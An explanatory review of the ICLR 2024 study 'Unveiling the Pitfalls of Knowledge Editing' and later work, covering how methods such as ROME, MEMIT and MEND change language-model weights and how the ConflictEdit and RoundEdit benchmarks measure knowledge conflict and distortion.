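# Side effects of knowledge editing: the ZJUNLP study "Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing" and what followed

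## What knowledge editing is and how an edit is usually tested

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without training the model again. Most methods alter a small fraction of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The edited model should give a new answer to one question and otherwise behave as before. It is harder to check that the rest of its behavior is unchanged than to check the new answer. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for two kinds of damage that the usual tests miss.

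Models are edited because their knowledge goes out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues showed a chatbot that denied Lionel Messi had won a World Cup because its knowledge ended in January 2022. They also listed biased and offensive answers as things one might want to remove. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that retraining a large model to make a few such corrections can cost far too much.

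Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May). An edit replaces the object and is written (s, r, o → o*). In this example, it changes Theresa May to Boris Johnson. The model contains no list of triples, so researchers find out what it has stored by giving it a prompt such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" and looking at the probabilities of the possible next words.

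### How the methods change the weights

Li and colleagues tested four methods. The simplest, fine-tuning (FT), is ordinary training on one example. The loss is −log P(o* | prompt), which is large when the new object o* is improbable, and gradient descent adjusts the weights of one layer until the loss is low. The loss includes no term for other facts, and FT has long been considered a poor editing method. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the training procedure. Researchers had trained the model on each fact until it learned it before moving to the next, but repeated passes over all the edits in small batches worked much better. The FT scores in the 2024 paper come from the older procedure.

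MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the same gradient but passes it through a small editor network before updating the weights. A weight matrix with d rows and d columns has d² entries, and d is around 10,000 in some models, so a network that took in the whole gradient would be enormous. But the gradient for a single token (a word or piece of a word) is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The editor network takes in these two vectors and returns altered versions of them. MEND multiplies the altered vectors, scales the product by a learned step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. Each product has rank one, so the sum over the tokens of a short prompt is a low-rank update.

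The editor network must first be trained on practice edits. One part of its training loss rewards the model for giving the new answer to a rephrased question, and the other penalizes any change in the model's output on an unrelated input. All the practice edits start from the unedited model, so after a few real edits the network is working on weights unlike those it was trained on.

ROME relies on a claim about where a model stores facts. These models are transformers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately through two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored parts of the original computation one at a time. Over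 1,000 statements, restoring feed-forward output in the middle layers at the last token of the name raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention output at the same token raised it by 1.6 points.

They therefore treat the second feed-forward matrix, W, as a key-value store. The vector that enters it is a key, which stands for the subject, and the vector that leaves it is a value, which holds what the model has stored about that subject. An edit then takes three steps:

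1. Find the key k. ROME runs the subject's name through the model after a number of short random prefixes and averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token.
2. Find the value v. Gradient descent, applied to a vector and not to the weights, searches for an output that makes the model predict o*. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were.
3. Write the pair into the matrix with a rank-one change:

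Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is the uncentered covariance of the keys, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the edit stores the new fact without error. The output for any other key x changes by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀx, which is small when x has little in common with k but rarely zero.

The key depends only on the subject, while the value contains both the relation and the object. Swapping the subject and object of a fact therefore changes its key. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

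MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues designed to insert thousands of facts at once, spreads the change over several layers, numbers 3 to 8 in the case of GPT-J. It computes the vector that the last of these layers should produce, then works upward. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. The change within each layer is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

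where K holds the new keys, R is the difference between the wanted values and the values W gives at present, and C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight. A larger weight protects old facts at the expense of new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* puts the contrast neatly: in the account of *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT settles for a least-squares fit.

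*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that builds on MEMIT. The method projects the change to the model's weights onto the null space of a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, meaning the directions in which a change leaves the outputs for those facts (almost) the same. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that performance was stable up to 3,000 sequential edits, each applied on top of the last, and declined after about 5,000.

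### The standard tests

Four tests have become usual, and the prime minister edit can illustrate all of them.

*Reliability* means that the model gives the new answer, such as "Boris Johnson" when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" *Generalization* means that it also gives the new answer when the question is rephrased, as in "Who is the UK PM?" *Locality* means that its answers to unrelated questions, such as one about Messi's team, stay the same.

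*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced *portability*, which concerns what follows from an edit. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister, the answer to the one-hop question "Where was the UK's prime minister born?" changes from Eastbourne to New York. Yao and colleagues kept only one-hop questions whose second link the model already knew, so that a failure could be attributed to the edit rather than to a gap in the model's knowledge. They also replaced the subject's name with an alias ("Britain") and, for suitable one-to-one relations, asked the question in reverse ("Boris Johnson is the prime minister of which country?"). In the notation of the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), the reversed edit is (o → o*, r̃, s), where r̃ is the inverse relation.

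Yao and colleagues tested single edits to GPT-J on the ZsRE question-answering dataset, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. All figures are percentages. Their FT variant trains the layer that ROME edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Alias | Reversed relation | One hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 |
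| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |

MEND, ROME and MEMIT appear to nearly solve the first three tests, but they fail on portability about half the time or more. The low alias scores of ROME and MEMIT are perhaps to be expected, since both methods compute their key from one particular name.

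The meaning of a high score also varies between the standard tests. Yao and colleagues counted an edit as reliable only if the new object was the model's most probable answer. The CounterFact benchmark, a set of 21,919 deliberately false edits released with ROME, requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one, so a model can pass even if it would answer with neither.

Locality scores depend just as heavily on the questions. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT2-XL with FT and then asked randomly chosen ZsRE questions, accuracy was 23.2%, only slightly below the unedited model's 24.2%. CounterFact tests neighboring subjects, for which the old object is the correct answer. The unedited model gave the correct object a higher probability than the new one 78.1% of the time. That figure fell to 40.4% after FT and 75.4% after ROME. The damage from FT was to facts close to the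 edited one, which random questions seldom test.

### What single-edit tests leave out

The default procedure, as Yao and colleagues described it, is to make one edit, run the tests, restore the original weights and go on to the next edit. The model never holds two edits at once, so this procedure can't measure how one edit affects another.

Suppose that, after the Johnson edit, a second edit makes the model complete "Rishi Sunak is the prime minister of" with "the United Kingdom". Each edit can pass its own reliability test. But ROME stores the first edit at the key for the United Kingdom and the second at the key for Rishi Sunak, and it doesn't remove the first when it adds the second. The model may therefore still name Johnson when asked who leads the UK. The MEMIT paper excludes conflicting requests from its edit lists, but Meng and colleagues defined a conflict as two different objects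 for the same subject and relation, so this pair would not be excluded.

Sequential editing comes closer to real use. In tests by Yao and colleagues, MEND had declined badly by ten edits and ROME by a hundred, while MEMIT declined more slowly. Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in sequence to LLaMA3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. On ZsRE, the success rate was 2.01% for ROME, 34.62% for MEMIT and 94.47% for AlphaEdit. These tests measure how performance declines as edits accumulate, but they do not isolate pairs of logically related edits, which could cause errors at the second edit, long before any general decline.

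Locality tests that ask only about other subjects also miss an edit's effects on other correct answers to the same question. For example, a person may have attended three universities, and an edit that promotes one of them can make the model less likely to name the other two. Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of editing's side effects, that such shifts can accumulate over consecutive edits.

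### The 2024 paper and its scope

Li and colleagues examine these two gaps in their paper. The six authors, from Zhejiang University and Tencent, first posted it in October 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Two of them, Zhoubo Li and Yunzhi Yao, also co-wrote the portability paper.

"Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing" examines two possible side effects. Knowledge conflict occurs when a later edit fails to displace what an earlier, logically related edit put in. Knowledge distortion occurs when editing shifts the model's probabilities over the several correct answers to one question. The study tests for conflict with ConflictEdit, a set of paired related edits, and for distortion with RoundEdit, a set of facts to edit away and then edit back. Both benchmarks were built from Wikidata, the public database of facts. Hsueh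 and colleagues reasonably relate them to older measures, classing ConflictEdit as a test of portability and generalization and RoundEdit as a test of locality.

The experiments used GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Both are now old, and small by present standards. Results do not necessarily carry over between these models and others. Yao and colleagues found that ROME reached 99.34% reliability on GPT-NeoX-20B but only 22.23% on the smaller OPT-13B, apparently because a matrix that ROME has to invert was not invertible in OPT-13B. Suresh and Hariharan likewise found that AlphaEdit's advantage did not extend evenly to newer model families.

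The paper also left out every method that keeps the weights unchanged, whether by retrieving stored edits or by putting the new fact in the prompt, so its findings may not apply to those methods. IKE, a prompting method, scored 92.96% on the reversed questions in Yao and colleagues' GPT-J tests, about twice the score of ROME or MEMIT.

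## Experiments with two related edits: does the second replace the first?

A second edit can change the same fact as the first, or it can affect that fact through a logical link. Li and colleagues tested both cases with ConflictEdit, and in each they expected the later edit to replace the earlier one.

A *coverage* pair edits the same fact twice, first (s, r, o₁ → o₂) and then (s, r, o₂ → o₃). These pairs serve as a baseline, along with single edits directly from o₁ to o₃.

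In a *reverse* pair, the second edit uses the inverse of the first edit's relation. The first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. If Jacques has only one spouse, the second edit makes the first out of date. The old fact, kₒ, is (Marie, husband, Jacques), and the new fact, kₙ, is (Maurice, husband, Jacques). A model with a knowledge conflict still completes "Jacques is the husband of" with "Marie".

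In a *composite* pair, the two edits are linked by a third fact, the tied fact, which neither edit is meant to change. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes Shakespeare's writing language from French to German. The tied fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare. Li and colleagues expect the model to conclude that *Hamlet* is in German, so kₒ is (Hamlet, written in, French) and kₙ is (Hamlet, written in, German).

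### Building the pairs

Li and colleagues started from logical rules that connect Wikidata relations. Some rules involve two relations, such as "husband" and "wife". Others involve three, such as the rule that if x's mother is y and y's spouse is z, then x's father is z. They picked suitable rules by hand and queried Wikidata for facts that fit them, finding an average of about 50,000 combinations per rule. After dropping numerical entries and combinations that repeated an entity, they sampled new objects as targets for the edits.

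A composite pair makes sense only if the model can recall the tied fact before editing. Li and colleagues therefore prompted each model for that fact and kept the case if the output contained the right object. GPT2-XL recalled fewer of these facts than GPT-J. In the data they released, the composite set for GPT2-XL has 2,000 cases and every other set has 2,500. To test generalization, they also wrote a prompt for each relation, had GPT-4 produce 20 paraphrases, and kept the best ten.

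### Measuring what remains of the first edit

Let pₘ be a probability in the model after the first edit and p′ the same probability after both. The *Conflict Score* (CS) is the share of cases in which the new fact ends up more probable than the old one:

CS = share of cases with p′(kₙ) > p′(kₒ)

Li and colleagues computed the score in two ways. The explicit score tests the new fact with the second edit's own prompt, so it is based on the probability of "Maurice" after "Jacques's wife is". The implicit score uses the relation from the first edit and is based on the probability of "Jacques" after "Maurice's husband is". For the Shakespeare pair, the explicit prompt is about Shakespeare's language and the implicit prompt is about the language of *Hamlet*.

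*Conflict Magnitude* (CM) is the proportion of the old fact's probability that the second edit removes:

CM = [pₘ(kₒ) − p′(kₒ)] / pₘ(kₒ)

*Tied Fact Damage* (TFD) uses the same formula, with the tied fact in place of kₒ. A good result is a high magnitude and a low damage. Both scores use the model after the first edit as their baseline, so they leave out any harm that edit did to the tied fact.

A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after the first edit the model gives "Jacques" a probability of 0.90 as Marie's husband, and that after the second edit it still gives 0.89. The magnitude is (0.90 − 0.89) / 0.90, or about 1%, so the first edit is almost intact. If the model now gives "Maurice" 0.95 as Jacques's wife, it repeats the second edit on request, and the case passes the explicit test because 0.95 is more than 0.89. If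 it gives "Jacques" only 0.02 as Maurice's husband, the case fails the implicit test.

The explicit score is the weakest of these measures. It compares answers to two different prompts, so when both edits succeed about equally well, the result is close to random.

### Results on reverse pairs

On GPT-J, all four methods scored 100% on single edits. They also handled coverage pairs well, with Conflict Scores between 95.88% and 100% and magnitudes between 82.41% and 99.90%. The indirect pairs gave very different results (all figures are percentages):

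| Measure | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, explicit score | 99.60 | 88.92 | 56.84 | 55.16 |
| Reverse, implicit score | 4.16 | 6.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverse, magnitude | 97.20 | 60.72 | 0.06 | −1.18 |
| Composite, explicit score | 96.68 | 83.04 | 77.60 | 75.48 |
| Composite, implicit score | 88.92 | 73.52 | 29.24 | 49.28 |
| Composite, magnitude | 88.98 | 63.99 | 39.27 | 28.78 |
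| Composite, tied fact damage | 89.97 | 42.95 | 81.02 | 64.51 |

For ROME and MEMIT, the second edit in a reverse pair had essentially no effect on the first. MEMIT's negative magnitude means that the old fact became slightly more probable. GPT2-XL showed the same pattern, with magnitudes of −0.65% for ROME and −1.60% for MEMIT. The paper's discussion lists MEND and MEMIT as the methods that keep the old fact, but according to its figures they are ROME and MEMIT, while MEND removed about 60% of the old fact's probability on both models.

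As with the two prime minister edits, ROME and MEMIT store the changes at different subjects' keys, here Marie's and Jacques's, so the answer stored for Marie remains. Neither edit changes what is stored at Maurice's key, which the implicit question uses. In a coverage pair, both edits have the same subject, so the second overwrites the first.

FT removed the old fact but did not replace it with the new one. The small probability that remained for Jacques as Marie's husband was usually still higher than the probability of Jacques as Maurice's husband, which is why the implicit score was 4.16%.

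Li and colleagues connect these results to the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" tends to fail when asked for the same fact in reverse. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most editing methods have serious deficiencies in the reverse direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the cause in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They compared training objectives and found that a model answers reversed questions only if training has made it predict the entity the question asks for. Their measurements are consistent with the model storing the two directions as separate entries.

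Current models show a milder form of the reversal curse for facts they learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports GPT-5's recall as 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in a multiple-choice format, which suggests that the models store the link but have trouble retrieving it. This may not hold for edited facts, because training text often states a fact in both directions, while an edit usually states it in only one.

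### Results on composite pairs

FT scored best on composite pairs, with an implicit score of 88.92%, but the tied fact also lost 89.97% of its probability. If FT had taught the model the edit and its consequences, the model should still have treated *Hamlet* as one of Shakespeare's works. It seems more likely that FT weakened many associations at once, including the old fact. A locality score for these pairs would have helped settle this, but Li and colleagues did not publish one.

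MEND did less damage than FT on both models, though on GPT2-XL the tied fact still lost 72.09% of its probability. Li and colleagues also trained MEND's editor network on ConflictEdit data, an advantage the other methods did not have.

The paper's examples suggest why ROME has a tied fact damage of 81.02% even though it targets subjects precisely. "The notable work of Shakespeare is *Hamlet*" has the same subject as the second edit, so ROME writes the new language at the key the tied fact depends on. A similar overlap may also explain part of ROME's success at displacing the old fact, since many of the rules concern families, relatives often share a surname, and ROME takes its key at the last token of the name.

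### Must the last edit win?

The scores make sense only if there is one right way to reconcile two edits. That is a reasonable assumption for coverage pairs, at least if the edits come from one trusted person who is keeping a model up to date. With several editors, how to reconcile edits becomes a matter of policy. *CollabEdit* (2024), which deals with edits from many clients, leaves the choice between conflicting requests to a rule set in advance, such as first come, first served.

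The assumption is less certain for composite pairs. The rule in the Shakespeare example is that if *Hamlet* is Shakespeare's notable work and is in French, then he wrote in French. Under the second edit, he wrote in German. This contradicts the rule's conclusion only if he wrote in a single language, and even then one could give up either premise. One could conclude that *Hamlet* is in German, as Li and colleagues expect, or that it is in French but someone else wrote it.

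*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty affects editing in general. Philosophers have studied belief revision for decades without settling on one account of which beliefs a rational agent should give up. In the paper's example, someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots can't tell from that fact alone whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An edit request also comes without a source or any indication of how strong the evidence is, and a person would want to know both before dropping an old belief.

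An example in the appendix of the ConflictEdit paper shows the problem. The first edit changes the spouse of Mary Leakey from Louis Leakey to Mary Campbell of Mamore. The second changes the father of Philip Leakey, Mary's son, from Mary Campbell of Mamore to Andres Ehin. The model should then conclude that Mary Leakey's spouse is Andres Ehin, although a child's father need not be married to the mother. Random targets produce many such odd cases, and it is hard to say what a sensible model should believe after accepting them. Such edits also differ from real corrections. Hase and colleagues point out that the edits in almost all evaluations change true answers to false ones, and that earlier work found this easier than fixing a model's mistakes.

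Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right answer is known, and editing still failed, so badly posed questions can't account for the whole failure. They trained a small model of 83 million parameters on sentences about an artificial world where, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They used a Bayesian model of the same data to calculate the exact probability that each belief should have after an edit, treating the edit as a stated amount of evidence. The edited model always gave the new answer on the edited prompt, but where the edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and they tested only one form of low-rank fine-tuning.

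The objection is even weaker for reverse pairs. If marriage is exclusive, "Marie's husband is Jacques" and "Jacques's wife is Maurice" can't both be true, so a model that outputs both is inconsistent regardless of which edit should take precedence.

### Later evidence

In 2024, Hsueh and colleagues reran tests from the paper, but nobody appears to have published ConflictEdit results for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The evidence on newer models comes from related tests.

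In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied edits that share a subject but don't contradict each other, such as a player's team and his citizenship. Existing data had few such cases. CounterFact averages 1.1 edits per subject, while their benchmark averages 4.9. They tested six methods on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The first edit deteriorated most when the last one had the same subject. The keys of two such edits were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

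This is the opposite of the reverse-pair failure, in which an edit that should disappear survives because the later edit has a different subject. Here the later edit has the same subject, so it overwrites an edit that should survive. In both cases the outcome depends on the overlap between the edits' keys, not on whether the edits logically conflict.

Researchers have made some progress on shared subjects. The method in *EAMET* (2025) stayed stable on models including Qwen2.5-7B as the number of edits per subject rose, while the other methods declined. But *BetaEdit* (2026) lists several edits to one subject among the settings that are difficult for its own method, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still describes the resulting interference and overwriting as an open problem. *FABLE* (2026) reports only a slight decline on 100 pairs of conflicting descriptions with Llama3-8B-Instruct,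 but the goal was for the model to learn both descriptions, so the test provides little evidence about whether a second edit replaces the first.

Old answers can also return after unrelated updates. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, edited two newer models with CounterFact and then with a second dataset. With MEMIT, facts overwritten in the first round came back in 6.38% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 12.68% on Qwen-3-4B. Their own method, which trains the model to favor the new answer over the old one, lowered these rates to 3.71% and 7.72%. The rates are far below ROME's near-total failure on reverse pairs, but these tests don't include reversed queries.

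In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of newer models, applying AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. As they increased the number of training examples, answers to direct questions changed at first and then leveled off or got worse. Answers to reversed questions hardly changed, which they read as a sign that contradictory knowledge remained. They define a *conflict rate* as the proportion of queries on which a model supports two incompatible statements, such as Paris being the capital of both France and Germany. In open-ended answers, the rate of new contradictions was 30% for editing and 12% for unlearning, which aims to suppress a fact. These contradictions are between an edit and the model's other knowledge, so they do not show how often one edit fails to displace another. They do suggest that the underlying problem persists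 in larger models and with a newer method.

### Checking edits against a knowledge graph

Li and colleagues proposed catching conflicts before an edit reaches the model, by comparing it with a knowledge graph, a database of fact triples. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, built a prototype. Three of them had also worked on the ConflictEdit paper. The system handles a request as follows:

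1. A small language model turns the request into a triple.
2. A controller looks for the same subject and relation in the graph. If the graph already holds the identical triple, nothing happens. If it holds a different object, the controller subtracts the stored weight change for the old edit and replaces the triple.
3. If the relation has an inverse, the controller adds the reversed triple too and checks for conflicts there.
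4. The editor changes the model in both directions and saves the new weight change for later use.

After the first edit to Marie's marriage, the graph would also record that Jacques's wife is Marie. The request to make Maurice his wife then contradicts that entry, so the system can detect a conflict that ROME or MEMIT alone would miss.

Zhang and colleagues tested OneEdit on facts about American politicians. With MEMIT as the editor, OneEdit raised accuracy on reversed questions from 58.1% to 95.7% on GPT-J and from 66.5% to 92.3% on Qwen2-7B. When two users edited the same fact in turn, it raised this accuracy from 15.6% to 84.9% on GPT-J, but reliability fell from 99.8% to 83.3%. OneEdit writes the reversed fact into the model as a separate edit, so the higher scores do not mean that the model learned to reason backward. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes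 a similar approach for models that can fill in missing words in any order, installing keys from both sides of a statement.

The system relies on its graph, which began with about 500 entities. Zhang and colleagues found that performance drops when the graph lacks a relevant fact or the first model misreads a request. They check for coverage and reverse conflicts and use logical rules to add facts that follow from an edit, but they don't describe a check for composite conflicts.

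Rollback has limits as well. Zhang and colleagues say that it removes an earlier edit perfectly, but for ROME this is guaranteed only if no other edit has followed. Suppose a later edit stored the value v₂ at key k₂. Subtracting the first edit's weight change, Λ₁(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, leaves the output at that key as

v₂ − Λ₁(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂

The error is small if the two subjects have little in common. But if both edits concern the same subject, their keys are nearly equal, and undoing one can damage the other. There is also no stored change to subtract for facts the model learned in its original training.

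Rollback also requires someone to have kept the records. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to reverse selected edits without them. The method shrinks selected components of the edited weight matrix. This largely preserved the other edits, whereas editing the unwanted facts again was more likely to damage those other edits.

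## Experiments that edit a fact and then edit it back

With RoundEdit, Li and colleagues turned from conflict to knowledge distortion, the shift that editing causes among several right answers to one question. One edit on its own is hard to judge. If it corrects a wrong answer, the original model's probabilities are a poor guide to what the edited model should do. RoundEdit therefore makes two edits that end where they began:

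(s, r, o₁ → o*), then (s, r, o* → o₁)

Here o₁ is one of the right answers and o* is a wrong one. Li and colleagues expect the final model to do at least as well as the original.

In one case, Wikidata lists five places of education for James J. Lovelace. The first edit replaces the United States Army Command and General Staff College with the Cranbrook Educational Community, and the second edit puts the college back. The experiment tests how this affects the other four answers, which include Indiana University and the Naval War College.

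To build the dataset, Li and colleagues picked relations that can have several objects, dropped questions with ten or more answers, and filtered the rest by the probabilities each model gave them. They made two splits of 2,500 cases. In the Easy split, the restored answer is close in meaning to the other right answers, as with Lovelace's colleges. In the Hard split, it is more distant, as with the varied awards of the Israeli writer Uri Avnery. An edit that makes one answer more likely may do the same for similar answers, so the Easy split should show less distortion.

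### Three scores

*Distortion* (D) measures how far the balance among the right answers has shifted. Li and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the right answers so that they add up to one. Let P be the result before the two edits, Q the result after them, and M the average of the two. Distortion is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

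It is zero if nothing has changed and, with natural logarithms, can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). The published values go up to 16.12, so they are presumably multiplied by 100.

The *Ignore Rate* (IR) is the share of right answers, other than o₁, that have lost probability. The *Failure Rate* (FR) is the share of cases with an Ignore Rate above 50%.

Suppose three right answers start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and end with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The second and third probabilities have both fallen, so the Ignore Rate is 100%. The averages of the starting and ending probabilities are 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. The two KL terms are about 0.087 and 0.116, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.10.

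If the answers' probabilities instead end at 0.502, 0.299 and 0.199, the divergence is only about 0.000002, but the Ignore Rate is still 100% because it counts how many answers fell, regardless of how far.

The scores can also differ in the other direction, because the Ignore Rate uses the probabilities before rescaling. If the answers' probabilities go from 0.050, 0.030 and 0.020 to 0.60, 0.04 and 0.03, all of them have risen, so the Ignore Rate is zero. The divergence is again about 0.10, because the first answer's share of the total has grown from 50% to about 90%.

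### Results

These are the GPT-J results. The last row is for Multi-Label Edit (MLE), a remedy that Li and colleagues propose.

| Method | Easy: success | Easy: D | Easy: IR | Hard: success | Hard: D | Hard: IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 99.96 | 9.59 | 96.43 | 100.00 | 16.12 | 97.48 |
| MEND | 99.44 | 8.55 | 90.96 | 99.12 | 14.35 | 87.64 |
| ROME | 99.66 | 6.91 | 67.35 | 99.80 | 13.95 | 78.98 |
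| MEMIT | 99.52 | 6.44 | 56.91 | 99.72 | 13.50 | 72.03 |
| MEMIT + MLE | 93.96 | 2.11 | 2.48 | 80.34 | 2.72 | 3.84 |

The four standard methods succeeded at nearly every edit, but most of the other correct answers lost probability. Each method's Failure Rate was within four points of its Ignore Rate.

Li and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT disturb the model's knowledge less than FT and MEND do. The Ignore Rates support this conclusion, but the Distortion scores support it only on GPT-J. On GPT2-XL, ROME had the highest Distortion of the four methods on both splits, reaching 14.86 on Hard.

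"Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing" also reports that the Ignore Rates of ROME and MEMIT differ more between the splits, and treats this as a sign that these methods carry an edit over to related answers. The pattern is weaker on GPT2-XL, where the gap is about seven points for ROME, six for FT and three for MEMIT.

### Writing in several right answers at once

Multi-Label Edit uses MEMIT's ability to make many edits at once to write three correct answers to the same question into the model, so that the edit doesn't favor just one of them. On the Hard split with GPT-J, this lowered MEMIT's Ignore Rate from 72.03 to 3.84 and its Distortion from 13.50 to 2.72. Success fell from 99.72 to 80.34 on GPT-J, but only from 88.12 to 86.64 on GPT2-XL.

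The drop on GPT-J is worse than it looks. Success is averaged over both edits, and each edit passes if its new object is more probable than its old one. A model that neither edit changed would usually fail the first and pass the second, scoring about 50. The useful range is therefore about 50 to 100, and MLE loses roughly two-fifths of it.

MEMIT's design may explain this. The three facts have the same subject, so their keys are nearly the same. A least-squares fit can't return three different values for one key, so it returns a compromise between them.

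MLE also requires someone to know the other right answers beforehand, and Li and colleagues took them from a knowledge graph. The Ignore Rate is low partly because the method writes into the model some of the answers that the score then checks. MLE helps less with a question whose right answers nobody has listed.

### Problems with the measure

If the probabilities of the other answers changed at random, about half would fall, so an Ignore Rate should be compared with 50, not zero. MEMIT's rates on GPT2-XL were close to that baseline, at 49.98 on Easy and 53.38 on Hard.

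Even a harmless method might score above 50, because the second edit pushes the probability of o₁ toward 1 rather than back to its original value. This leaves less probability for the other answers.

For ROME, the algebra makes this clear. Both edits concern the same subject and use essentially the same key k. If the first edit stores the value v₁ and the second stores v₂, the final matrix is

W + (v₂ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

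The wrong answer's value, v₁, cancels out. The result has the same form as a single edit that stores v₂ in the original model, and the first edit matters only through its influence on the search for v₂. The distortion comes from the difference between v₂ and the original value, Wk, and is mostly overshoot from the second edit, with little direct residue from the first.

The Distortion scores still indicate large shifts in the output. If the paper uses natural logarithms, MEMIT's 13.50 is a bigger change than the invented one from 0.50 to 0.90. But a model's output can shift a lot without the model losing the underlying knowledge. Hsueh and colleagues tested IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt and changes no weights, so deleting the prompt restores the model's original behavior exactly. IKE's Ignore Rate was 73.53 and its Distortion 13.43, almost the same as MEMIT's on GPT-J Hard.

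They also tested SERAC, which keeps edits in an external memory. If a classifier decides that a question concerns a stored edit, a second model answers it. Otherwise the original model does. SERAC had an Ignore Rate of 99.62 but a Distortion of only 3.78, so nearly all the other answers lost probability while their proportions changed little. Hsueh and colleagues suggest that the classifier missed most of the edits, which is consistent with the success score of 50.14. But if the original model had answered every question, no probability would have changed and the Ignore Rate would be zero, so something else must have lowered the probabilities.

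### Is the damage irreversible?

Li and colleagues write that editing can "irrevocably warp" a model's knowledge and may do "irreversible damage". RoundEdit, however, shows only that a second edit doesn't undo the first. Anyone with a copy of the original weights can reload them, and a system such as OneEdit can subtract a weight change it has saved. It is harder to say whether the original knowledge can be recovered from the edited weights alone.

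In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single change that would undo many different edits. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches individual weights in the edited matrix on or off. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 copies of a model, each with a different edit. The training objective favored masks that made the original answer more probable than the edited one, switched off few weights, and kept the output close to the original model's.

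They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. For edits made with ROME and MEMIT on three models (GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B), the original answer became more probable than the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases. Training the mask required the original model, but a mask learned from other facts can hardly contain the answers for new subjects, so those answers must come from the remaining weights.

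In GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2, Holmov and colleagues traced much of the edited answer's advantage to attention layers after the edited layer. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without erasing them. When they made ROME edits with the mask already in place, editing success fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on the weights the mask switches off.

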